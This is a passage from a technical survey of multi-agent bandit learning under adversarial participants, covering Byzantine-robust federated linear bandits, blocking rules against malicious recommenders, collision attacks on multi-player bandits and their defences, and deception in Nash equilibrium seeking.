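When 20 of 100 agents lie, cooperation still removes 70% of the regret, but the 80 honest agents do no better than 11 would if they cooperated without any liars. The two terms are equal at M = 1/α², which is 400 agents for α = 0.05 and 25 for α = 0.2. Adding agents beyond that point helps little. If a fifth of the agents lie, even an unlimited network does no better than a network of 25 honest agents.

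These figures are for the hardest problems, whose gaps shrink as T grows. If the gap Δ is fixed and the run is long, the coordinator drops all inferior arms well before the end. The same derivation then gives each agent a regret of order (α + 1/√M)² × d/Δ, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 agents, the remaining fraction is 1%, 2.25% or 9% for α = 0, 0.05 or 0.2.

### Why the Byzantine term cannot disappear

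To prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of order α√T, Mitra and colleagues compare two problems with two arms each. Arm 1 is the same in both. Arm 2 is slightly worse than arm 1 in one and slightly better in the other, and its average reward differs between them by a little more than 2α/√T.

Over T rounds, this difference shifts the sum of an agent's rewards by a little more than 2α√T, while chance typically shifts it by √T, so honest agents report nearly the same data in both problems. In each problem, the Byzantine agents report the kind of data that would be more common in the other. When a share α of the agents lie this way, the coordinator's data have exactly the same distribution in both problems. Adding agents does not help, because each new agent is just as likely to be a liar.

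The coordinator can only guess, and each wrong choice costs at least α/√T. Over T rounds, the expected regret of each honest agent is at least α√T/8 in one of the two problems. (The theorem gives a constant above 1, but the proof yields 1/8.)

The proof covers only methods that assign the same arm to every agent in each round. An honest agent could instead give more weight to its own data, but the difference between the problems is too small for one agent to detect reliably in T rounds unless α is large. The upper and lower bounds match only for a fixed number of features, since the upper bound contains α√(dT) and the lower bound α√T. Mitra and colleagues leave open whether the √d is necessary and how much harm liars can do on a given problem with larger gaps. For α = 0.2 and a million rounds, the gap in the proof is about 0.0003, compared with 0.02 between products A and B.

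### Tests and extensions of RCLB

In simulations with 50 arms and five features, Byzantine agents lowered high rewards by 5 and raised low ones by 5, while the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 1. When 10% of agents were Byzantine, a non-robust version of RCLB that used the mean had linear regret. RCLB's regret stayed sublinear and was close to that of the non-robust version with no Byzantine agents. It fell as the number of agents rose from 20 to 80 and rose with the Byzantine share, consistent with the bound. With 100 agents, 10% of them Byzantine, it was also considerably lower than the regret of agents working alone.

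In a second attack, the liars knew θ and all the honest reports. They chose their own reports so that the mean of all estimates was exactly −θ, which makes the worst arm look best. This misled the version that used the mean but did not mislead RCLB.

The analysis assumes normally distributed noise. If the noise is only known to have bounded variance, a trimmed mean can replace the median, but √α then replaces α in the bound. This raises the Byzantine term in the table's second row from 0.05 to 0.22.

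Mitra and colleagues also extend the method to rewards that depend on the features through a known curve, as in a logistic model of clicks. Here the coordinator does have to estimate a whole vector robustly, and the factor becomes α√log(1/α) + √(d/M), so cooperation helps only if there are many more agents than features. For contextual bandits, in which the features change every round, they recover the original bound, but the agents have to report after every pull because the coordinator chooses a new arm each time.

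### The geometric median and private reports

RCLB gives every agent the same arms. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022), each device receives its own set of arms in each round, drawn from a distribution that all devices share. An attacker may corrupt a device in only some rounds, and regret counts only in the rounds without an attack. More than half of the devices must be reliable throughout.

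In Byzantine-UCB, each device runs a linear form of UCB and periodically sends the coordinator a vector and a matrix that summarise its choices and rewards. The coordinator combines these reports using the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them (for single numbers, the ordinary median). Each report pulls on this point with the same strength, however far away it is, so a minority of false reports cannot move it arbitrarily far.

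The algorithm does not need α as an input, but its guarantee is much weaker than RCLB's. Regret per device is of order dT^(3/4). Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. The exponent is larger because devices with different lists collect different data. After t rounds, the geometric median of their sums can differ from the honest mean by order √t, so the algorithm has to widen its confidence bonus by a factor of order T^(1/4).

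A device that is never attacked would therefore have a better guarantee working alone, with regret of order d√T. Communication helps devices that are occasionally attacked. Jadbabaie and colleagues show that without it, total regret can be of order αMT.

If the coordinator knows that α is small, it can split the reports into 3αM groups, average each group, and take the geometric median of the averages. The regret then grows as α^(1/4) × T^(3/4) + √T. The first term is no larger than the second only if α is at most 1/T. Even if only 1% of the agents lie, the first term is still almost a third of the original T^(3/4) term.

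Jadbabaie and colleagues also combine robustness with privacy, which Dubey and Pentland had left as an open problem. They use differential privacy, which requires that changing any one message barely alters the probabilities of what other devices do. A hijacked device could leave out the random noise that hides its data, so the coordinator adds the noise instead. Every device must therefore trust the coordinator with its original messages.

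The coordinator needs running totals of the messages, and if it added separate noise to every message, the noise would build up in these totals. It therefore arranges the messages in a binary tree, in blocks of size one, two, four, eight and so on, and adds noise to the sum of each block. A running total of n messages combines at most about log₂ n blocks, with one noise term each.

The regret bound then grows with d^(3/2) instead of d, but the exponent of T stays at 3/4. Privacy also makes it harder to reduce communication. A message that covers more rounds can reveal more, so the noise must grow in proportion to the time between messages. The devices communicate about √T times on a fixed schedule. Algorithms without protection against Byzantine devices need only about M log T exchanges because each device decides when to request one, but a Byzantine device could request one in every round.

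### Results of 2026 for learning with states

Two recent papers apply robust estimation at a coordinator to Q-learning, in which an agent moves through a series of states and learns the value of each action in each state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, use a median of means. Their method converges to the exact values as the data grow without limit and uses a constant number of communication rounds, up to logarithmic factors. A month later, Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for a related algorithm, in which the harm from Byzantine agents also vanishes as each honest agent collects more data. Fed-MoM-UCB cannot guarantee this because its honest agents have different average rewards, whereas all agents in the Q-learning papers interact with the same environment.

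## Blocking agents that recommend bad arms

Medians and trimmed means work on numerical reports, so they can't be used when agents send one another only the name of an arm. In that setting, a malicious agent can do harm only by making others waste pulls on bad arms.

### Agents that trust every recommendation

Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2020), in *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits*, designed such a system for agents that trust one another. Each agent runs UCB only on its active arms, which are a sticky set of about K/M arms that it always explores and two others that can be replaced. Time is divided into phases of increasing length. For example, if phase j ends at round j², a million rounds contain 1,000 phases. After each phase, an agent asks a random neighbour which arm that neighbour pulled most during the phase. If that arm is not already active,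 it replaces the less-pulled of the agent's two non-sticky arms.

With 100 products and 50 servers, each server has four active products. A server may drop the best product by mistake, but the server that has it in its sticky set never does, and will recommend it again. Once all servers recommend the best product, the active sets stop changing, and each server has at most three inferior products to explore instead of 99. Reaching this point takes much longer on a ring than when every server can ask every other.

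Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) proved in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* that a single malicious agent eventually removes this gain, however many honest agents there are. If the malicious agent just recommends arms at random, every inferior arm keeps returning to each honest agent's active set. UCB mostly stops pulling an inferior arm after a number of pulls of order log t / Δ(a)², but this number grows with t, so the agent pulls the arm a few more times when it returns. Regret is eventually at least of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ(a) over all inferior arms, as it is for an agent working alone.

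This takes a long time if malicious agents are rare. In a million rounds, a server asks the one malicious server among 50 only about 20 times, so it receives at most about 20 bad products from that server. That is still several times the three it would otherwise have to explore.

### Longer and longer blocks

Vial and colleagues propose that agents stop asking neighbours whose advice turns out badly. An agent blocks a neighbour if the arm that neighbour recommended is not the one the agent pulls most in the next phase. A block that starts at round t lasts until about round t².

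Suppose a malicious server recommends a bad product at round 100, and the recipient blocks the server until round 10,000. If the server then recommends another bad product, the next block lasts until round 100 million, well past the end of a million-round run. The length of a block depends only on when it starts, so a malicious server gains nothing by giving good advice first. Vial and colleagues compare the rule to the policy of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations.

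Honest agents also block one another early on. After 100 rounds, a server with four active products has shown each about 25 times, and its observed sales rates are typically off by about 0.09. It may therefore recommend the wrong product, or recommend a good one that happens to sell badly at the recipient. A server whose active products are all poor can only recommend a poor one. Permanent blocks could therefore cut servers off from the one that has the best product among its active products. Under the squaring rule, blocks for early mistakes expire fairly soon, while an agent that still recommends bad arms late in the run gets very few further chances to recommend.

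### What each malicious agent can still do

Suppose f of the M agents are malicious and every agent can ask every other. Each honest agent's regret is then of order

(f + K/(M − f)) × log T / Δ,

plus a term that does not depend on T. If f is large, the bound is instead K log T / Δ, the same as for an agent working alone.

Each malicious agent adds regret equivalent to only a constant number of arms. Once all honest agents have identified the best arm, only malicious agents recommend other arms. Until round T^(1/K), even exploring all K arms adds regret of at most order K × log(T^(1/K)) / Δ = log T / Δ, as much as one arm adds over the whole run. After that, each bad recommendation gets the malicious agent blocked until the round number has been squared, and about log₂ K squarings take T^(1/K) to T. With 100 arms, a malicious agent can make only about seven more bad recommendations. Earlier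 recommendations do less harm because log t is smaller, and a finer calculation reduces the total to the equivalent of about three arms per malicious agent.

If the shop's sticky sets divide 100 products among 50 servers and ten of the servers are malicious, no honest server permanently explores the 20 products assigned to those ten. If the best product is among them, the honest servers could permanently miss it and have linear regret. Vial and colleagues avoid this by drawing larger, overlapping sets at random. If each set has K log(1/ε) / (M − f) arms, at least one honest agent has the best arm with probability 1 − ε. The operator needs a rough estimate of the number of honest agents to choose this size.

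The table applies the bound to 100 products and 50 servers, with ε = 0.05 and equal gaps. The last column shows how many inferior products a server working alone would have to explore to get the same bound.

| Malicious servers | Sticky products per server | Equivalent number of inferior products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 8 | 45 |
| 25 | 12 | 94 |
| 30 | 15 | 99 (no gain) |

The potential gain is larger when there are more arms. With 1,000 products and only 20 honest servers among the 50, the equivalent number is 247 out of 999. Unlike the filter of Hu and colleagues, blocking does not need an honest majority among an agent's neighbours, because each agent tests recommendations on its own rewards.

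For the same reason, blocking offers no protection if an adversary alters those rewards. A server that sees no sales of product A because someone erases them will block the neighbours that correctly recommend A. Blocking also begins only after the recipient has tried the bad arm. The certificates that Shi proposes would let the recipient reject the arm at once, but they require verifying rewards.

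With eight sticky arms, a smallest gap of 0.1 and the squaring rule, the part of the bound that does not depend on T contains a term of order (8/0.1²)⁸, or about 10²³. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a run of a million rounds, and simulations are a better guide. Vial and colleagues simulated 25 honest and ten malicious agents with 100 arms. Blocking led to less than half the regret of trusting all advice, and the regret was closer to that of agents who knew from the start whom to block than to that of agents working alone.

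In one version of the test, the malicious agents recommended whichever inactive inferior arm the recipient had tried least. UCB gives such an arm a large bonus and may pull it more than the best arm during the next phase. The trusting agents' regret rose sharply partway through the run, and Vial and colleagues think this happened because the recommendations made those agents discard the best arm.

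### A line of agents that block one another

When all agents can ask one another, each can get the best arm directly from the agent that has it in its sticky set. In a sparser network, the recommendation has to pass through other agents, which may be blocking one another. Vial and colleagues showed in 2022 that their own blocking rule can then delay the spread of the best arm for an extremely long time.

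Their example has L honest agents in a line, who all share one malicious neighbour, and L arms with noiseless rewards. One arm is the best, almost half are mediocre and nearly equal, and the other half always give zero. The agents in the right half of the line start with only the zero-reward arms. R1, R2 and R3 are the first three of these agents.

1. The malicious agent recommends a mediocre arm to R2.
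2. R2 then asks R1, which knows only zero-reward arms and honestly recommends one of them.
3. This arm does worse than the mediocre one, so R2 blocks R1. Until the block ends, the best arm cannot reach R2 from the left.
4. When the block is about to end, the malicious agent recommends a slightly better mediocre arm to R3. R3 asks R2, finds the recommended arm slightly worse than its own, and blocks R2 for far longer.

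The malicious agent repeats this along the line, staying one step ahead of the best arm. Its first move comes in phase 256, its second in phase 66,564 and its third in about phase 4.4 billion. The rest of the time, it recommends whichever active arm the recipient is about to pull most, so nobody blocks it.

The expected time for the best arm to reach the end of the line is doubly exponential in L, at least of order exp(exp(L/3)). Without blocking, a rumour would travel down the line in a number of phases proportional to L. Until the best arm arrives, the last agent's expected regret is at least of order T / log⁷T, which is nearly linear in T.

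The proof relies on a very unlikely chain of events. For example, R1 must ask the malicious agent, and neither of its honest neighbours, in each of the first 255 phases, which has a probability below 1 in 10¹²¹. The expected delay is still doubly exponential because, as the line gets longer, the delay in those rare cases grows faster than their probability shrinks. The theorem rules out a polynomial guarantee for this rule that covers every network, but it does not establish how the rule performs in a typical run.

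### Blocking only when one's own choice is stable

In each step of the example, an honest agent blocks its neighbour just after switching to a new favourite arm. The refined rule prevents this. An agent now blocks the sender of a recommendation only if

- it has pulled the recommended arm no more than κ times in total by the end of the next phase;
- its own most-pulled arm has stayed the same since phase θ.

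Both κ and the required period of stability grow with time. R2 no longer blocks R1, because R2 has only just switched to the mediocre arm. By the time R2's choice counts as stable, R1 has almost certainly asked R2 for a recommendation and received that arm. Whatever R1 recommends afterwards is about as good or better, so R2 pulls it often enough not to block R1. The same reasoning applies to any two honest neighbours, so honest agents eventually stop blocking one another and the best arm spreads through the network.

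After that, honest agents recommend only the best arm, and a bad recommendation goes no further than the agent that receives it. An agent's regret bound therefore depends on its number of malicious neighbours instead of f, the number in the whole network. In the shop with ten malicious servers and eight sticky products, a server with two malicious neighbours has the equivalent of 21 inferior products to explore, compared with 45 when all servers are connected. A server with no malicious neighbours has nine, the same as if there were no malicious servers. Malicious agents elsewhere can still slow the spread of the best arm, but the delay only adds a term to the regret bound that is polynomial in the other quantities and does not grow with T. The honest agents must form a connected network among themselves, or a malicious agent could cut some of them off from the best arm.

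In Vial and colleagues' example settings, κ is j^(1/3) / (K²S) in phase j, where S is the size of a sticky set. With 100 arms and S = 4, κ stays below one pull for the first 6 × 10¹³ phases. Agents pull any new arm at least once, so they would never block anyone in a run of practical length. Their experiments used settings that the theorem does not cover, with κ = j^1.5 and a requirement that the agent's favourite arm stay the same for about log j phases. In phase 100, an agent then blocks the sender if it has pulled the recommended arm at most 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds and has kept the same favourite for about five phases.

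### Tests on random networks

The 2022 experiments again used 25 honest agents, ten malicious ones and 100 arms. The best arm had an average reward of 0.95 and the second best 0.85. Each possible link existed with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4, and Vial and colleagues ran 100 trials for each case. The malicious agents recommended either random inferior arms or, as before, the inactive inferior arm that the recipient had tried least.

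With all links present, the old rule had lower average regret than the refined one because it blocks malicious agents more aggressively, though the difference was not statistically significant against the smarter strategy. With half the links, however, the old rule could do worse than trusting everyone. With a quarter of the links and the smarter strategy, it did worse than having every agent run UCB alone. Its results also varied much more from trial to trial, which suggests that the best arm sometimes spread very slowly among agents.

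The refined rule had lower regret than both trusting everyone and working alone in all of these networks. It did better with fewer links, since an honest agent had ten malicious neighbours on average in the full network but 2.5 in the sparsest. Tests with average rewards taken from film ratings gave similar results. In another test, malicious agents recommended the second-best arm to agents that did not yet have the best one. With half the links present, the refined rule had less than half the regret of the old one.

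### Agreement through a blockchain

Blocking helps agents find the best arm, but they never learn accurate averages for the arms they do not explore. In *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2024), Xu and Klabjan argue that some applications need those averages. For example, a manufacturer of smart-home devices may want to know how much customers use each product. Malicious participants may also disrupt the coordination system, leaving honest ones with no rewards.

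The proposed algorithm, BC-UCB, uses a blockchain, a shared record to which participants can only add blocks of data that they have agreed on. In each round:

1. Every participant chooses an arm and sends its average rewards to a group of validators, who are themselves participants.
2. The validators discard averages based on too few pulls and trim the highest and lowest of the rest. They compare the numbers of pulls by secure multi-party computation, which combines private inputs without revealing them.
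3. One validator, the commander, signs its filtered list and sends it to the others, who sign it and pass it on. Digital signatures prevent anyone from altering the list unnoticed or inventing a message from an honest validator. Other commanders then repeat the procedure.
4. If most validators agree, a program on the blockchain calculates the common averages and approves the block. Only then do participants receive and observe their rewards. If the validators don't agree, nobody receives anything.

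If an accepted average includes a malicious participant's report, each honest participant pays a charge and the malicious ones receive a payment. Xu and Klabjan intend this to encourage malicious participants to send reports, so that the honest ones can identify them.

The regret bounds are of order log T, under different assumptions about who is honest. The first theorem requires at least two thirds of the participants to be honest and uses a fixed charge. Another requires half to be honest and uses a charge that shrinks as the common averages become more accurate. Further theorems allow an honest minority, but only if the attackers specialise. For example, nearly half of the participants may send false averages and nearly half may disrupt the agreement, as long as those who disrupt it report truthful averages. The filter then still receives mostly truthful averages, but real attackers have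 no reason to limit themselves in this way.

The design also depends on some of the information it is meant to discover. Applying the charge requires knowing which participants are malicious, and the payment system could then simply ignore them. One method of choosing commanders also requires this knowledge, because it gives honest and malicious participants different probabilities of selection.

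The proof of the first theorem has another gap. It assumes that the filter removes every malicious report, but a malicious participant can evade trimming by reporting a plausible average. Honest participants would then incur the fixed loss in every round, so their regret would be linear. Xu and Klabjan acknowledge this in a later section, where they add the assumption that false averages differ from true ones by a minimum amount.

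Even if the theorem holds, it does not show that cooperation helps. The constant in the bound grows with the number of honest participants, because the proof uses a very loose estimate of the error in the common averages. For 40 honest servers, each server's bound is at least 30 times that of a server running UCB alone. The privacy protection is also incomplete. The pull counts in the blocks are encrypted, but the blocks also record which arm each participant pulled, so anyone who can read the blockchain can work out the counts.

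The validators have to reach agreement in every round. Suppose that all 50 servers are validators, each takes one turn as commander, and every other server passes the commander's list on once. They would send about 120,000 messages per round, or 120 billion over a million rounds. Under the blocking rule, the same servers exchange at most 50,000 recommendations in that time. Xu and Klabjan report no experiments, so there is no evidence that the blockchain achieves lower regret than the blocking rule.

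## Influencing other learners through one's own actions

All the attackers described so far alter rewards, add false records or send misleading messages. An agent can also harm others just by choosing an arm, if their rewards depend on its choice. For example, two radio devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time block each other. The shop's servers do not affect one another in this way, because two servers can sell the same product at once.

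Suppose five honest devices share ten channels. The channels are the arms, and the reward is the quality of a transmission, between 0 and 1. Devices that choose the same channel in the same round collide, and all of them get 0. Ideally, each device has one of the five best channels to itself, so regret is how far the devices' total reward falls short of what those five channels would give. The gap Δ is now the difference between the fifth-best and sixth-best channels. A device observes its own reward and whether it collided, but has no separate link to the others.

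*Attacking Multi-Player Bandits and How to Robustify Them* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2024) studies hostile devices that deliberately collide with M honest ones. Here C is the number of rounds in which at least one attacker collides with an honest device. The attackers want to keep C small because the law protects licensed users of a channel and prolonged interference can bring heavy penalties.

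### Breaking coordination with a few collisions

Honest agents need some procedure for dividing up the channels, and this procedure is what the attackers exploit. Mahesh and colleagues examined six published algorithms. In each case, a number of collisions of order log T is enough to cause linear regret, and for five of the six a single attacker can do it. The extended version of the paper, *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2022), describes the attacks:

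- In Musical Chairs, agents first explore at random. Each then tries good channels until it finds a free one, and stays there for ever. The attacker explores too, occupies the best channel for K log T rounds, and leaves. With ten channels and a million rounds, that is 139 rounds. By then the others have almost certainly settled elsewhere, and the best channel stays empty.
- In SIC-MMAB, agents send each other their averages in binary, with a collision for 1 and no collision for 0. The attacker poses as an ordinary agent and collides with one victim throughout the exploration. It then sends the victim false averages that make a randomly chosen channel look best, and the victim commits to that channel.
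- SIC-GT uses the same kind of signalling, but the agents punish any deviation for the rest of the run by choosing channels at random. The attacker takes part normally in the initial phase and then causes one collision. The punishment does the rest.
- CNJ and CUJ were built to withstand attackers that follow a fixed, known procedure. An attacker that instead imitates an honest agent for the first few rounds makes the others count one agent too many. They then rotate over M + 1 channels for ever, although the attacker has left.

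SIC-MMAB also has a simpler weakness. Its agents estimate how many agents there are by counting collisions, and an attacker can inflate that estimate with at most 2K collisions. In the example, 20 collisions can make a device estimate that there are at least 11 agents, and it will later try to use an eleventh channel that does not exist.

### Selfish and hostile agents

*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) introduces SIC-GT, an algorithm that deters selfish agents by threatening a punishment that would reduce their reward. The threat does not deter a hostile agent whose goal is to make the others lose reward, because the punishment reduces their reward too.

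Boursier and Perchet explain why one algorithm cannot easily handle both hostile and selfish agents. If a hostile agent keeps blocking the best channel, the others should move away. But a selfish agent could then pretend to be hostile and have the best channel to itself. To deter it, the others must keep colliding with it there, which also lowers their own rewards.

### Restarting together

RESYNC, the defence by Mahesh and colleagues, doesn't punish anyone. When a collision suggests that something has gone wrong, the agents go back to exploring and start again together. Each agent must know M, T and Δ, and have its own number from 1 to M. An epoch lasts

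8K log(2K²T) / Δ² + 2M² + M

rounds, apart from rounding, and an agent spends each epoch either exploring or exploiting. An exploration epoch has four parts:

1. The agents hop through all K channels, each starting from a different one, so that they do not collide with one another. They ignore the reward from any round with a collision, and an agent that has had a collision plans to restart.
2. Each agent in turn stays on one agreed good channel for M rounds. If another agent is exploiting, it will pass through that channel during this time, and the collision reveals that the group is out of step.
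3. The agents tell one another whether to restart. An agent that wants a restart collides with each of the others in turn, while one that does not stays on its own channel.
4. All exploring agents stay on the agreed good channel for M rounds. Any agent that is exploiting collides with them and takes this as a call to return to exploration.

In an exploitation epoch, the agents rotate through the M best channels. A collision in the last M rounds sends an agent back to exploration.

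The design works because attackers cannot remove collisions and so cannot block a real alarm, although they can cause false alarms by adding collisions. If any agent still lacks data on some channel, all agents keep exploring, whatever the attackers do. If a collision sends only some agents back to exploration, they bring the others back by the end of the next epoch. After one more epoch without an attack, all agents are exploiting again.

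### The cost of a false alarm

The agents cannot distinguish a false alarm from a real one, so they have to respond to both. With five devices, ten channels, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, an epoch lasts about 153,000 rounds, so the run contains six full epochs. Without an attack, the devices explore in the first epoch and exploit in the other five.

Suppose an attacker collides with one device in the last round of epoch 2. That device explores in epoch 3 while the other four exploit, all five explore in epoch 4, and they exploit together again in epoch 5. If the attacker collides with a device again at the end of epoch 5, the five don't all exploit in epoch 6 either. Two collisions have then reduced the number of epochs in which all five devices exploit from five to two.

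Mahesh and colleagues prove that each hostile collision can disturb only a constant number of epochs. In each disturbed round, the M agents together lose at most M, so total regret is at most of order

C × M × (M² + K log(K²T) / Δ²).

The 2022 version has one fewer factor of M because its proof allows for a loss of only one unit per round across the whole group.

No algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to C. Suppose an attacker picks a channel at random and occupies it for C rounds. The channel is one of the M best with probability M/K. In that case, the honest agents lose at least Δ in each of those rounds, since they must either collide or use a worse channel. The expected regret is therefore at least CΔM/K.

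The two bounds agree only in how they depend on C. In the example, the lower bound is 0.05 units of reward per hostile round, whereas under RESYNC one collision can disturb 306,000 rounds. It is unknown how much of this difference a better algorithm could remove.

In the experiments, five honest agents shared ten channels with two attackers for 100,000 rounds. The attackers blocked two channels for 3,000 rounds at the start and again from round 50,000. Regret grew linearly under Musical Chairs and SIC-MMAB, but under RESYNC it rose only in the first 6,000 rounds and for about 6,000 rounds after the second attack. However, the agents explored for only 3,000 rounds per epoch, while the proof requires about 538,000 for the smallest gap allowed in the tests (0.05), which is more than five times the length of the run.

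### Protected signals

False alarms do much less harm if agents can tell whether they collided with an honest agent or an attacker. In some radio systems, they could learn this from acknowledgement signals. Mahesh and colleagues use this information in RESYNC2, so an attacker can no longer forge a restart signal. The agents repeat exploration blocks of 2K rounds until they have enough data, and then exploit for the rest of the run. A hostile collision can spoil at most one block, or 20 rounds in the example. Total regret is of order CKM + KM log(K²T) / Δ², and the agents can work out M and their own numbers during the run.

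Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks*, consider devices in different places, so the quality of a channel may vary between devices. The agents have to find the best assignment of channels to devices. Attacks in order log T rounds are enough to make earlier algorithms for this problem settle on a wrong assignment. In the new algorithm, the agents also exchange single bits in order log T rounds, over a link that the attackers cannot touch. Its regret is of order log^(1+x) T + W, where x is any chosen number between 0 and 1, and W is the number of rounds with an attack on any channel. The harm from attacks is no longer multiplied by the length of an epoch, but only because the agents have a safe link, which RESYNC does not need.

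An adversary that sets the rewards, but is not itself a player, has less power to disrupt signalling. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) considers agents that cannot distinguish a collision from a reward of zero. They again signal by colliding, and the adversary can block a signal by setting rewards to zero. But regret is measured against the best fixed set of channels under the same rewards, so a channel set to zero adds nothing to that benchmark either, and the adversary gives up regret it could have caused by not blocking the signal. Gan proved a regret bound of order M^(3/2) × √(KT) × log²(KMT) for an adversary that fixes all rewards in advance, which disproved a conjecture that regret must grow at least as T^(2/3). If the adversary can react to the agents' choices, linear regret is unavoidable unless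 the agents share a source of random numbers.

### Learning from random trial steps

A collision is easy to notice, but when actions are continuous, as with prices or quantities, a participant can mislead another learner through small changes that look like ordinary exploration.

*Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two competing firms that learn by varying their prices in regular waves. A firm that knows the frequency of its rival's wave can add the same wave to its own price. The rival then misjudges how buyers respond and raises its price too far, which increases the deceiver's profit. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the method to random variations, but the deceiver must measure them exactly and in real time. *The Deceptive Bandit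 Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows that a noisy signal is enough, even if the deceiver receives it only some of the time.

In their model, two players choose actions x1 and x2 and want to minimise their costs, J1 and J2. Both costs depend on both actions. Neither player knows the formulas, and each observes only its own cost. If actions are single numbers, an ordinary player i does the following in each round:

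1. It tosses a coin to choose a direction u_i, either +1 or −1, and plays x_i + s × u_i, where s is a small trial step.
2. It observes its cost J_i and calculates the estimate g_i = J_i × u_i / s.
3. It changes x_i slightly in the direction that the estimate suggests will lower its cost.

A single estimate is very noisy. But if the other player's action stays the same, the average over both directions is the cost after a step up minus the cost after a step down, divided by 2s, which is approximately the slope of the cost. When both players choose their directions independently, their actions approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can lower its cost by changing only its own action.

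### How the deceiver biases the estimate

Let player 2 be the deceiver. Before it acts, it receives a signal about the victim's current direction,

θ = λ × u1 + w.

Here λ is a random factor with average Γ, and w is noise. Both are independent of the directions that the players choose in that round. If the deceiver receives u1 exactly in half of the rounds and nothing in the others, Γ is 0.5. It then plays

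x2 + s × u2 + c × s × θ,

where c is the coupling strength. (This c has nothing to do with C.) Write ∂1J1 for the slope of the victim's cost with respect to its own action and ∂2J1 for the slope with respect to the deceiver's action. For a small s, the victim observes a cost of about

J1 + s × u1 × ∂1J1 + s × (u2 + cλu1 + cw) × ∂2J1.

To get its estimate, the victim multiplies this by u1/s. Since u1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the terms with u1, u1u2 and u1w average to zero. The square of u1 is always 1, so two terms remain:

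average of g1 = ∂1J1 + cΓ × ∂2J1.

The second term is the bias. When the victim moves, the deceiver tends to move too, and the victim attributes the whole change in cost to its own step. A smaller trial step does not help, because it reduces both players' effects on the cost in the same proportion. The deceiver's estimate does not have this bias, because the signal is independent of u2. When actions have several components, Γ is a matrix and the bias is cΓᵀ∇₂J₁.

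Every cost that the victim observes is genuine. Verifying rewards, as Shi proposes against corrupted data, would therefore not reveal the deception.

### The deceptive equilibrium

The players now approach a point where the victim's biased slope and the deceiver's true slope are both zero:

∂1J1 + cΓ × ∂2J1 = 0 and ∂2J2 = 0.

Tang and colleagues call this the deceptive Nash equilibrium. If it lies at the edge of the permitted range, the condition is that neither player appears to gain from any permitted move. The deceptive equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a different game, which the victim is unknowingly playing.

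A simple example, not from the paper, shows the effect. Let

J1 = ½(x1 − 1)² + ½x1x2 and J2 = ½(x2 − 1)² + ½x1x2,

with actions between 0 and 2. Each player would like its own action to be 1, but the shared term makes high actions costly for both. Without deception, the conditions are x1 − 1 + ½x2 = 0 and x2 − 1 + ½x1 = 0, so both actions are 2/3.

In this example, the players are at this point, the trial step is 0.1, and the deceiver knows the victim's direction exactly, so Γ = 1. We ignore the deceiver's own random steps, which average out. If the deceiver stays still, the victim's cost is 0.283 whether it steps up or down, so the victim has no reason to move. With c = 0.5, the deceiver moves by 0.05 in the same direction as the victim, which makes the victim's cost 0.302 after a step up and 0.269 after a step down, so the victim lowers its action.

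Since ∂2J1 = ½x1, the victim's condition becomes 1.25x1 + 0.5x2 = 1. Solving this together with the deceiver's unchanged condition gives x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.75. The table also gives the results for other coupling strengths.

| Coupling strength c | Victim's action x1 | Deceiver's action x2 | Victim's cost J1 | Deceiver's cost J2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0 (no deception) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
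| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.219 |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.792 | 0.335 | 0.187 |

With c = 0.5, the deceiver's cost falls by about a fifth and the victim's rises by about an eighth. With c = −0.5, the deceiver moves against the victim's steps, which raises its own cost and lowers the victim's.

Tang and colleagues analyse deception at equilibria that are not at the edge of the permitted range. A weak coupling shifts such an equilibrium if Γᵀ∇₂J₁ is not zero there. If it is zero, for example because the deceiver's action has no effect on the victim's cost at that point, the deceiver cannot move the equilibrium. To profit, the deceiver also needs its own cost to depend on the victim's action. The paper gives an exact condition under which some coupling strength, positive or negative, lowers the deceiver's cost.

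### Convergence to the deceptive equilibrium

The convergence proof assumes that the original game is strongly monotone. In a game with this property, the players' slopes always push their actions towards a single equilibrium, with a strength of at least some number γ. Deception can reduce that strength to

γ′ = γ − |c| × L × ‖Γ‖,

where L limits how quickly ∇₂J₁ can change and ‖Γ‖ is the size of Γ. The guarantee holds as long as γ′ is positive. In the example, γ and L are both 0.5, so any c between −1 and 1 is covered.

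Let V(t) be the expected squared distance from the deceptive equilibrium after t rounds, and η the size of the players' adjustments. Apart from a small correction for keeping trial steps within the permitted range,

V(t+1) ≤ (1 − ηγ′) × V(t) + aη²/s² + bηs²,

where a and b are constants. The pull towards the equilibrium shrinks the distance, while noise and the approximation of the slopes add to it. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a large enough constant, the result is

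V(t) ≤ A/(s²t) + Bs²,

with new constants A and B. A small trial step makes the final error smaller but the estimates noisier, because the players divide by s. To bring V down to a target ε, they need s² of order ε and a number of rounds of order 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds.

This rate is of the same order as without deception, so the victim cannot rely on failed or erratic learning as a warning sign. However, a strong coupling worsens the constants, and the deceiver must then keep its main action further from the edge of its permitted range, which leaves room for larger trial steps.

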